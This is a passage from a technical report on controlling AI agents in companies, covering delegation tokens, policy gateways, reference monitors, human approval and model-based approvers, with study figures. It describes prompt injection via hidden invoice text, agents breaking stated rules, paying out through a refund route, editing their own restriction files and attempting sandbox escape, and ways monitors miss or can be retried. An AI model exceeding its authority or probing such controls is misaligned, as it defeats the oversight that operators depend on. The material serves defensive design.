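NIST expects agents on employees' own machines to remain common because developers like them, even though they make it harder to keep a central record of agents. It suggests running these agents in a restricted environment, such as a container, which limits the files they can reach and the commands they can run. This reduces the damage an agent can do, but does not by itself distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in other systems' logs.

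Giving each agent its own account solves the attribution problem but can recreate Hardy's confused deputy problem. Suppose the invoice agent's account can pay any supplier, and a junior clerk who may only view invoices asks the agent to pay one. If the payment system checks only the agent's account, the payment goes through. The system needs to check which agent is making the request, for whom it is acting, and what that person has the right to delegate.

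### Delegating the invoice run

Delegation passes limited authority from a principal to an agent. Organisations can do this with an existing protocol in which a program trades one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for internet standards, published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. OpenAI describes a way to use this kind of exchange for agents. For the invoice agent, it could work as follows:

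1. The finance manager signs in through the company's identity service and asks the agent to pay the week's approved invoices.
2. The company's systems create a task token that names her, the running agent, the purpose and the limits of the task.
3. The agent reaches an invoice for $2,000. Its harness sends the task token to an authorisation server, with proof of the agent's own identity, and requests permission to make a payment in the payment system.
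4. The server checks the request against the task and returns a new token. The token works only in the payment system, only for making a payment, and only for a few minutes.
5. The harness presents the new token to the payment system, which checks it against its own rules before it pays.

The harness, or a separate credential service, can hold these tokens so that they never appear in the model's input. An attacker who hides text in an invoice then can't get the model to print the tokens, but might still get the agent to request a payment, so the limits on each token still matter.

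Limiting the token to one system and one kind of action would still not stop the subscription renewal, which is also a payment in the payment system. The token would have to include details such as the invoice number, the supplier's account and the amount. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which supports such details. The company also needs a reliable source for them, such as its list of approved invoices. If the server copies whatever the agent requests into the token, the token adds no protection.

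The company must also choose whether to use the protocol for impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the manager, so the payment system treats the agent as if it were her, and the company cannot tell which of them acted, just as with a borrowed session. In delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal, would make delegation consistent by providing separate fields for the person who authorised the work, the agent using that authority and the registered application.

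### Giving a sub-agent less authority

The invoice agent might create a sub-agent that checks a supplier's bank details and only needs to read supplier records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a way to calculate what such a sub-agent may do. Most authorisation systems check a single identity, usually the original user or the most recent caller. Tallam replaces this with a "composite principal", an ordered chain of every identity through which the authority passed. Each link records an identity, the capabilities it held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and how long the delegation lasts.

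The central rule is attenuation: a delegate can receive some or all of its delegator's capabilities, but never more. For example, a manager can read invoices, read supplier records, pay approved invoices and sign contracts. She delegates the first three capabilities to an invoice agent, which delegates only the reading of supplier records to a sub-agent. If K₀, K₁ and K₂ are the sets of capabilities held by the manager, the invoice agent and the sub-agent, then K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀.

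When the sub-agent tries to act, the system computes its effective authority, K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂, using only capabilities that have not expired. Here K* contains just the power to read supplier records, so an attacker who takes over the sub-agent can read those records but can't make a payment. Each delegator also signs its link in the chain, so nobody can add a capability later without forging a signature.

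Similarly, a delegation can't outlast the one it came from. Suppose the manager delegates at 9:00 for an hour, and the agent delegates at 9:50 for half an hour. The second delegation is shorter but would run until 10:20. The intersection prevents this, because the manager's capabilities expire at 10:00, along with everything that depends on them. But because the chain records what she held at 9:00, the agents can keep working under her authority until 10:00 even if she loses her job at 9:30, unless someone revokes it. Organisations should therefore keep delegation periods short.

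#### Limits of attenuation

Attenuation limits how much authority an attacker can misuse, but the system needs another check to detect the misuse. Tallam claims that attenuation prevents the confused deputy problem, and it does in the junior clerk's case, because the clerk is in the chain and has no power to pay. In a prompt injection, the chain contains the manager and her agent but not the attacker who wrote the hidden text. The manager and agent may both pay invoices, so an injected payment within their limits can still go through.

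Strict attenuation can also block legitimate work. An invoice agent might need to check a confidential list of suspected fraudsters that the finance manager is not allowed to read. Under Tallam's rule, she can't give the agent authority to do this. The company would have to run the check as a separate task for another principal, perhaps the fraud team, and return only a yes or no. This is safer than giving the agent extra powers, but takes more work to build.

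Tallam reports that attenuation held in every trial of a reference implementation of the system's decision-making component. The paper does not formally prove the design's guarantees or test the full system with live agents, so the trials support the logic of the rule more than its practicality in a large company.

Token exchange does not by itself enforce this rule. Tallam points out that a program can request, and may receive, broader permissions than an earlier agent in the chain held. A company can configure its authorisation server to refuse such requests, but this is harder to do across several companies. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the standard allows a token to list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the list over successive exchanges. They propose six ways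 to do so, which differ in how much of the chain each party discloses and whether others can verify it.

### The state of the standards

Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing methods to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using OAuth together with the IETF's work on how programs identify themselves across different systems. Kasselman defended this approach at a meeting in June. According to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026), he said that AI is software, that people tend to invent new protocols for it, and that identity has to come before authorisation. By September, the IETF working group on program identity had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, which is not yet a standard.

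NIST is at an earlier stage. It published its concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, received more than 600 formal responses. It plans a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. NIST had released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but not yet the draft project description.

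Organisations can already give agents separate identities, issue short-lived tokens and limit what each token allows. Within one company, a single authorisation server can ensure that sub-agents never receive more authority than their parent agents. When an agent hands work to another company's agent, the two companies still have to agree on how to represent the chain of delegation and which parts of it each will trust.

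## Policy enforcement: checking an action before it takes effect

A token that names the manager, the agent and the invoice lets the payment system identify who is asking and on whose behalf. The company still needs a control that decides whether this payment is allowed and blocks it if it isn't.

The company already requires a second signature on payments above $10,000. In the finance handbook, this is a written policy, which works because employees read it and expect trouble if they ignore it. In the agent's prompt, it is an instruction, which the model usually follows. In the payment system, it is a rule enforced by a program that holds any payment above $10,000. The wording may be the same in all three, but only the payment system stops the money whatever the model outputs. Lee and colleagues' agents sometimes broke even a rule that the user had stated. A program that compares two numbers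 does not fail in that way, though someone may enter the wrong limit.

Policies and instructions remain useful because people have to decide on a policy before anyone can program it, and an agent given the payment limit in its prompt wastes less time on payments that the system will refuse. OpenAI uses instructions to guide behaviour and relies on independent controls for containment.

### The reference monitor

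The standard account of enforcement comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It describes a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource. The monitor must be always invoked, so that no request goes around it; tamper-proof, so that nobody can alter it or its rules without authority; and small enough for people to verify that it works. An agent gateway, a service that checks an agent's requested actions before the company's systems carry them out, is a modern attempt at the same thing.

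A company must install a gateway correctly to ensure that every action goes through it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the agent's software requests permission from a central service, then carries out the action or drops it depending on the answer. If the agent also holds a credential that works in the payment system, faulty or hijacked software could make a payment without requesting permission. The company can close this gap by giving the credential only to the gateway, or by making the payment system reject any request that lacks proof of the gateway's approval. It also has to check for other ways around the gateway, since OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

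A gateway is also limited to checking what the harness exposes to it. According to Tallam, all harnesses let a control intervene when the agent calls a tool, but few expose the agent's plan. So a gateway can check each of ten payments as the agent makes it, but usually can't examine all ten before the first one goes out.

Many teams fail the second condition by putting the checks inside the agent's program. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement, because the same team changes the agent and its restrictions in the same release, and one fault can disable both. A coding agent might edit the file that holds its restrictions if it has access to the folder. A gateway on a separate machine, under separate accounts, is much harder for the agent to alter. The company still has to trust the gateway's administrators and protect their passwords.

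The third condition is the hardest to meet. The program that compares a request with the rules can be short, but its decision also depends on supplier lists, document labels and tool descriptions, which many departments maintain and nobody can verify in full. A gateway that uses a language model to decide fails this condition because nobody can determine by inspecting the model how it will respond to every request.

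### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers usually divide the check between two components. The policy enforcement point holds the requested action and then blocks or allows it. The policy decision point compares the action with the rules and returns a decision. When the invoice agent requests a payment, the payment system might send the supplier, the amount and the agent's identity to a decision service, wait for the reply and act on it. The finance department can then change the payment limit in one place, and every system that consults the service applies the new limit from the next request.

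The decision service needs rules that a program can evaluate. Writing rules in this form is known as policy as code. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from XACML, a 2005 standard, to two tools in current use: Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine, and Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The team, which works for the vendor SuperAgentX AI, proposes that a decision should also be able to carry obligations. For example, the payment system might release a payment only if it also notifies the treasurer.

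Teams can store rules written this way like any other software and review each change before it takes effect. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends running a new set of rules on past requests and listing every decision that would change. This is more useful than rereading the rules, because a small edit can have effects that its writer didn't expect.

OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Payment thresholds belong in the payment system, protections against unsafe code in the repository, and limits on outgoing data at the network's exit. A control placed further away has less information about the action and covers fewer routes to the effect. A network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system can't distinguish a payment of $2,000 from one of $200,000. A check on a tool called "pay invoice" misses money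 that leaves through a tool called "refund". In Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent found a gap of this kind when it paid out a grant by a route reserved for returned money. A signature check at the point where the money is released would have covered both routes.

But the system nearest the effect may lack other information. The company's mail server, for example, can examine an outgoing message but has no record of what the agent read before writing it. Tallam's five-plane architecture therefore makes decisions centrally and enforces them locally. A "reasoning plane" decides, using the delegation chain, the agent's plan and the session history. Four existing layers of security equipment then carry out the decision: the network, the identity system, the machine on which the agent runs, and the data stores.

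### Three rules for the invoice agent

Suppose the company extends the invoice agent's job to include customers' billing questions, and enforces these rules:

1. The agent may pay an unpaid invoice on the approved list, read customer records and send email outside the company.
2. A person must approve any payment above $10,000.
3. The agent may not send email outside the company after reading a customer record in the same task.

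Where several rules apply, a ban overrides a requirement for approval, which overrides a permission. The gateway refuses anything that no rule covers.

| Request | What the rules provide | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice for $2,000 | Permission to pay approved invoices | Allow |
| Pay an approved invoice for $15,000 | The same permission, and the need for approval above $10,000 | Send for review |
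| Renew the document-signing subscription | Nothing | Refuse |
| Read a customer's record, then email a summary to an outside address | Permission for each step, and a ban on the email once the agent has read the record | Allow the reading, refuse the email |

The renewal now fails because it matches no approved invoice, much as it would under Clark and Wilson's model. As with the payment token, the list of approved invoices has to come from the accounts system, not the agent.

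The result also depends on what the gateway does with a request that no rule covers. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses it, as the company's gateway does here. VeriWeave Govern, the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, sends it to a person. For a request x, let Q(x) be the set of rules that match it, and let G(x) equal 1 if the request comes with all the evidence those rules require, such as an approved change ticket, and 0 if it doesn't. The decision D(x) is then:

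- deny, if any rule in Q(x) denies the request;
- review, if no rule denies it but a rule in Q(x) calls for review, or G(x) = 0, or Q(x) is empty;
- allow, in every other case.

The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and adding a permission can never undo a ban. An agent also cannot turn a review into an approval by leaving out a document, because missing evidence can only make the decision stricter. For the subscription, sending unknown requests to a person works better than refusing them, since the manager may well want to renew it, but each request takes some of her time.

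### Policies that use the agent's history

The email to the outside address is a harder case for many existing engines. OPA evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so by itself it can't catch two steps that are each acceptable but together leak data.

A stateful policy also depends on what the agent has already done. When the invoice agent reads a customer's record, the gateway marks the task as having touched customer data. If the agent later tries to send an email outside the company, the gateway checks for the mark and blocks the email. Tallam ran a case of this kind, a confidential read followed by an external send, through a reference implementation of the decision-making component, which narrowed the agent's permissions. Narrowing permissions is one of six responses that the design offers in place of a plain yes or no. The gateway can also pause the agent, refer the decision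 to a person, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or reverse an action already taken.

Tallam argues that an engine without memory can't handle such policies properly, because feeding it the session's history leads to errors and slow decisions. This seems overstated for a policy as simple as the email ban, since the gateway can keep the mark itself and pass it to OPA with each request. But the gateway must handle requests in order. If the agent asks to read the record and send the email at the same time, the gateway may approve the email before setting the mark.

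It is harder to decide how long the mark should last. Suppose the agent saves the customer's details in a file, and a new task tomorrow sends the file to a supplier. If the mark belongs to the first task, it is gone by then. The mark can also be lost when the agent passes the details to a sub-agent. But if the mark lasts too long, an agent that reads one customer's record in the morning can't email any supplier that afternoon. The company could avoid both problems by attaching the mark to the data instead of the task, provided that every system that copies the data also copies the mark.

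Some policies need a running total. Tallam describes a support agent that must get approval for large refunds but could reach the same sum through several small credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval requirement to the ability to give out money, whichever tool the agent uses. By itself, this would require a person to approve even a $5 credit. A company would probably prefer to total each customer's credits and require approval once the total passes the limit.

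### Fixed rules and model-based judges

The alternative to a fixed rule is a second language model that reads the request, the task and the surrounding material, and judges whether the action serves what the principal asked for. This judge might catch an oddly worded invoice, or an ordinary-looking payment that would commit the company to a contract. A fixed rule can catch these things only if someone has turned them into a field that a program can check. But a judge may give different answers to the same case, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge.

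Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared a model, Gemma 4 31B, with three rule-based systems (VeriWeave Govern, OPA and Cedar) on 150 scenarios they constructed based on EU and Austrian law. Two people independently decided whether each action should go ahead, go to review or be refused, and they agreed on every case. The researchers then compared the answers from the model and the rule-based systems with these decisions.

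Gemma matched the human answers in 97.3% of cases, and each rule-based system matched them in 80.0%. None of the four systems allowed an action that the reviewers would have stopped. Each rule-based system made 30 errors, all needless reviews of actions that the reviewers would have allowed. Gemma made four errors. It sent to review one action that the reviewers would have allowed and three that they would have refused. The paper gives Gemma's rate of needless reviews as 2.67%, but that figure counts all four errors. By the paper's definition, the rate is one in 150, or 0.67%.

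This is weaker evidence for judges than it looks. The rules were stricter than the reviewers. The researchers' draft answers, written before the reviewers saw the cases, had also called for review in 30 cases that the reviewers would allow. Better-written rules might have closed most of the gap, so the 80.0% reflects one particular policy more than fixed rules in general. A system could wrongly allow an action in only 70 of the cases, and zero errors in 70 cases can't rule out a true error rate of about 4%. The researchers also didn't run Gemma on their separate set of attacks that manipulate the evidence, which is where a judge would most need testing.

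Gemma took 1.34 seconds on average to reach a decision, compared with 1.89 milliseconds for OPA and 8.56 milliseconds for Cedar. Gemma ran on a cloud service and the two engines ran on a different setup, so these times show only the rough size of the difference. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, an extra second per step is a noticeable delay, and the company pays for every call to the model.

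OpenAI would use fixed rules to enforce a payment threshold or block an unapproved destination, and a reviewing model to flag ambiguity and recommend referring a case to a person. The model's check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A company can build this into the gateway by allowing the model to make a decision stricter but never looser. An attacker who fools the model then gains nothing beyond what the fixed rules already permit. An overcautious model could still send the finance department more cases than it can review.

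### Measurements from 2026

Several groups published designs for this kind of enforcement in 2026. All the figures they report come from their own tests.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose a design that divides runtime governance into five "primitives": discovering agents, identifying them, deciding on their actions, keeping records that outsiders can verify, and checking whether an agent's components have changed. On every request, their decision service also checks a switch that lets an operator stop an agent at its next action. The system runs in a small number of private pilots, but the paper reports no measurements or pilot outcomes. The abstract lists four primitives as built, while the status table lists three as built and two as partial.

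In Tallam's tests, with a policy of 32 clauses and delegation chains of up to 16 identities, the decision-making component averaged about 5 to 15 microseconds (millionths of a second) per decision, and 99% of decisions took less than 20. That is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because a chain of four identities took less time than a chain of one. They also leave out the slower parts of the system, because Tallam simulated the agent and the four enforcement layers. Tallam estimates that a real identity system would take tens of milliseconds and that a detailed check on data could take seconds.

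Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested accuracy on a much larger scale, using 60,000 synthetic cases in 30 batches. The cases covered five fields of work and included forged signatures, outdated evidence and contradictory documents. VeriWeave Govern decided correctly in 98.9% of cases on average and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Ordinary role-based access control, which decides by the requester's role alone, was correct in 58.6%. The comparison favors VeriWeave Govern because the answer key follows the same logic of evidence and review that the researchers designed their system to apply, which role-based control cannot represent.

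In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time. Without the check on evidence, the system wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases. The figure was 21.2% without the rule that a ban overrides everything else, and 12.8% without the default of sending unknown actions to review. The exact figures depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers generated, but they suggest that a company needs more than a policy engine and a list of permissions.

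In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and the truck maker Scania measured how policy enforcement affects agents' work as well as security. Their "policy algebra" combines rules from several sources, such as the platform, team, user and agent. The strictest security level applies, the agent may use only the tools that every source permits, and an action needs approval if any source requires it. When one agent calls another, the restrictions carry over.

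The tests covered 612 runs containing 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a policy. The researchers compared the algebra with a simpler control that checks the user's role and a list of permitted tools.

| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-breaking actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Acceptable actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
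| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The stricter control therefore lowered the task completion rate by 3.8 percentage points. That drop is measured against a simpler control, so the drop compared with an agent under no control could be larger. Tallam cites a comparison with an undefended agent for an earlier defence called CaMeL, which completed 77% of the tasks in a public benchmark, while the undefended agent completed 84%.

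The 94.8% also includes actions that the system did not refuse outright. Of the 798 actions it represents, the system refused 619, or 73.5% of all the actions that broke a policy. It sent another 121 to a person, who could still approve some of them, and redirected 58, mostly by making an agent save its work before its budget ran out.

Tripathi and colleagues attribute most of the 44 actions that got through to wrong or missing information about the action: a document with the wrong sensitivity label, a tool with an incomplete description, or an outdated entry for a service. Attempts to escape a restricted environment succeeded most often, in 9 of 43 cases, mainly because the system had not fully classified the commands. The logic for combining rules worked as intended, so a company may improve enforcement more by correcting its labels than by buying a more sophisticated engine.

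### False blocks, delay and failure

A false block is a refusal or a hold on an action that should have gone ahead. Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. If a task needs 20 acceptable actions and each has a 4.2% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58%. At the simpler control's rate of 2.1%, it is about 35%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster around a few badly written rules, which would leave most tasks unaffected and make some nearly impossible to complete.

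People who face too many false blocks look for a way around the control. OpenAI warns that brittle systems push users towards less governed deployments, and says operators should be able to find out which control stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest starting in "shadow mode", in which the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. Staff compare its decisions with existing practice and correct the rules. They then switch on enforcement for the clearest cases and extend it gradually.

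Delay is a smaller problem when fixed rules make the decisions. Under the heaviest load that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested, 32 requests at a time, VeriWeave Govern answered 95% of requests within 109 milliseconds, including the time to record each decision. But an action that a person must review may wait for hours.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the gateway stops working. It can fail open, which lets agents carry on without checks, or fail closed, which blocks all their actions until it recovers. Oswal and Cadeddu choose to fail closed, arguing that a control that disappears during a fault protects the company only when nothing is wrong. Tallam makes the same choice, and would also stop an action if even one of the layers that must confirm it cannot do so. Because failing closed means a gateway outage stops every agent that depends on it, the gateway has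 to be as reliable as the most important of those agents.

For the invoice agent, failing closed (blocking actions when the policy check is unavailable) is clearly right, because suppliers can wait an hour for their money. The choice is less clear for an agent that restarts failed servers in a hospital, where doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting without the check. The servers themselves could enforce a short list of actions that such an agent may take while the check is down.

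A gateway may also fail unnoticed. While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a component meant to verify records had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also found a readiness check that could never report a problem. In both cases the software treated the absence of errors as proof of health. A security team can guard against this by regularly submitting a request the gateway should refuse, such as a payment to a fictitious supplier, and raising an alarm if it goes through.

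### Intentions that nobody wrote down

Even a gateway that never fails enforces only the rules people have already set. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues accept this limit for VeriWeave Govern, which applies the policies an organisation has chosen to encode. Suppose the invoice agent pays every approved invoice on Monday morning. Each payment goes to the right account and is below $10,000, but together they leave too little in the bank for Friday's wages. An experienced clerk would have held some of them back, but the gateway can do so only if someone at the company has already thought to add a minimum-balance rule.

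Refusing any action that no rule covers gives some protection against cases nobody foresaw. It stopped the subscription renewal because no permission covered it. It can't stop an agent from using a permission foolishly, and broader permissions leave room for more foolish uses. Tallam says much the same of the five-plane architecture, which keeps an agent within its authority but doesn't improve its judgement. To enforce a sensible order of payment, somebody has to define "sensible" in terms of amounts, dates and balances that a program can check. If nobody can, the company has to rely on the model's judgement or ask a person.

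## Human approval and where to require it

A company can involve a person before an agent acts, while it acts or afterwards. Approval means that a proposed action waits until someone or something independent of the agent allows it. Supervision means watching the agent work and stepping in if something looks wrong. Review means checking what it has done. If the invoice agent proposes a wrong payment of $15,000, an approver can refuse it. A supervisor has to notice it in time, and a reviewer can only try to get the money back.

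Experienced users of coding agents often move from approving each action to supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

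Supervision is reasonable for edits to code, which a developer can usually undo, but it is often too slow for actions that nobody can reverse. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an independent assessment of 100 commercial and public agents. In 38% of them, an irreversible action could finish before any monitoring was likely to respond. Another 37% kept good logs but had weak defences against harm, so their logs would mainly help investigators afterwards. The assessors reward vendors for openness, so some poor scores may reflect a lack of disclosure.

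### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Many organisations promise to keep a "human in the loop". Kale objects that the phrase doesn't specify which actions need approval, who gives it, or when the system must stop. An organisation has to settle these details even where the law requires human oversight.

The person who requested the work usually knows best whether a step serves it, but may not have the authority to approve it. A clerk can confirm that an invoice is genuine but can't commit the company to a new contract. A security analyst may recognise a suspicious destination but won't know whether the company still wants its document-signing subscription. So each kind of action needs its own approver, and a deputy for when that person is away. A request that nobody answers should expire without taking effect.

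The approver also needs to see what will happen. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. For example, an approver can answer "Send this customer's case history to this address outside the company?" but has almost no basis for answering "Allow the agent to use email?"

The gateway should write the approval question from the request it is about to carry out, because an agent misled by hidden text may describe a harmful step as routine. Kale points to research showing that attackers can target oversight itself. The approval should also cover only the exact action on the screen, because it offers no protection if the agent can change the address after the approver clicks "yes".

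### Choosing which actions need approval

OpenAI uses three measures to assess a deployment. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the security controls are working. Human approval mainly reduces the third measure, maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

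Kale sorts individual actions into four rough groups: observe, inform, modify and execute. The closer an action comes to changing access, availability or data, the stricter its approval should be. Reading logs may need no approval, but deleting data, revoking credentials or changing a policy on live systems probably should require it.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. The table applies both methods to this agent, with added permission to change records, close accounts and send the replies. Kale names the groups but doesn't define them precisely, so others might place some of these actions differently.

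| Action | Kale's group | What could happen without approval | Require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's case | Observe | Private data reaches an agent that didn't need it | No, but limit the cases it can open |
| Draft a reply | Inform | A bad draft, which staff can discard | No |
| Correct a customer's address | Modify | A wrong record, which staff can repair if the system keeps the old one | Yes, at least at first |
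| Close an account | Execute | A customer loses service | Yes |
| Send a reply | Inform or execute | Private data reaches a stranger | Yes |

The two methods differ most on sending a reply. A reply gives someone information without changing access, availability or data, so a hurried engineer using Kale's groups might file it under "inform" and let it through. OpenAI's measures make the danger clearer because they include whether effects persist, and a company can't recall a customer's medical details after sending them to a stranger. Kale's groups are quicker to apply, though, since a team can label a list of tools without analysing the whole deployment. A company could use them to sort actions first, then check every action in the two milder groups for effects it can't undo.

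OpenAI notes that approving outgoing replies can't undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. If this agent can also search the web, hidden text in a customer's message might get the agent to put another customer's details into a search query. The worst outcome the agent can complete is then still a disclosure, even though a person approves every email.

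How much protection human approval gives also depends on how much each approval covers. When a support worker approves replies one at a time, the agent can send only one email between decisions. If she glances at three drafts and releases a batch of 500, it can send all 500 before she decides again. The company could make batches safer with a fixed rule that replies go only to the address already on the case. That would keep one customer's details from most strangers, though a reply could still promise a refund the company never agreed to.

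### The time that approval takes

Figures from BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, give some idea of how many decisions a company might face. Over four weeks, coding agents on BeyondTrust customers' machines requested about 1.28 million shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) from about 132,000 prompts. *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus*, a German trade-press version of the announcement, reports these counts alongside the launch of BeyondTrust's product for controlling agents.

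If 1% of the commands needed approval, people would have to make 12,800 decisions in the four weeks, or 640 on each of the 20 working days. At one minute each, a day's decisions would take 10 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than one person's working day. A change to a live system might need ten minutes' thought, and at that rate the same decisions would occupy about 13 people full time. Approving every command at one minute each would occupy more than 130.

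These totals cover more than one company. The data came from customers' machines, and the agents requested the commands but did not necessarily run them (Trent, 2026, *One Prompt, Ten Commands*). The ratio of commands to prompts is more useful to a company planning its own approvals. At 9.7 commands per prompt and a 1% threshold, a company would need about one approval for every ten prompts. A developer who writes 30 prompts a day would face about three approvals, which is tolerable. A security team handling approvals for 100 such developers would face about 290 a day, or nearly five hours of work at about a minute each.

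Independent data support the rough size of the ratio. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from public software projects, contains 2.0 million tool calls from 230,000 prompts, or 8.7 per prompt. Tool calls include file reads and edits as well as shell commands, so the two ratios don't measure quite the same thing.

The 1% threshold is an assumption, and the workload is proportional to it. A company that lacks the staff for its chosen threshold can settle more cases with fixed rules or give its agents fewer powers that need approval. If it keeps the threshold and expects people to decide faster, they will probably make worse decisions.

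### How carefully people approve

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would accept them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, but they may do so because they dislike the design rather than because the plan is dangerous.

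Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

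These testers had no codebase of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts. The experiment also doesn't separate boredom from automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Anthropic was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to welcome the result. Even so, a company would need much better evidence than this before expecting approval prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

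Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Requiring approval for every action can therefore leave some of a company's machines with no approval at all. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*, Anthropic advises against this requirement because it adds friction without necessarily adding safety.

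People seem more willing to criticise an agent's work than its requests for permission. In *SWE-chat*, 45.7% of the analysed prompts to Claude Code contained a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Developers can see that a program doesn't work, but they can see little of what a shell command will do until it runs. This is a reason to ask people for fewer approvals and to describe the action's effects in each request. Approving a plan before work starts may also help, but only if the gateway then enforces it.

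### A second model as approver

A guardian agent is a model-based judge, like Gemma in Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' comparison, that can allow or block another agent's actions. OpenAI suggests placing guardian agents in the harness, where they can quickly evaluate access requests. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Microsoft version that monitors agents for risky behaviour and can restrict their access.

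Anthropic's description of its own approver, Claude Code's "auto mode", is the most detailed. The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and sends riskier actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and text hidden on a web page never reaches the classifier. A separate check scans the tool output for hidden text and warns the agent if it finds any.

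The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. Adding the second stage cut these false blocks to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

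In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second model has the same difficulty as the first in working out what a short instruction covers.

#### Whether this only moves the trust problem

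A company has to trust whichever reviewer it uses to check an agent, whether that is a person or a second model. If it can't trust the first model to stay within its task, it may seem to have no better reason to trust the second, especially if both come from the same developer. But in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed.

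The approver also has an easier job than the agent. It has no task to finish, so it isn't under the pressure that led Lee and colleagues' agents to break rules they had just written down. It judges one action at a time and doesn't have to read an attacker's text. These advantages come from its position in the system, so it would keep them even if both agents ran on the same model.

But the approver and the agent can still make the same mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction the same way. A low error rate in ordinary use also gives limited protection against a hijacked agent, which can keep trying. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping past, an agent that tried three different routes would succeed with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Repeated attempts at the same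 goal probably aren't independent, so the real figure may be lower, but the company should treat several blocks in one task as a warning.

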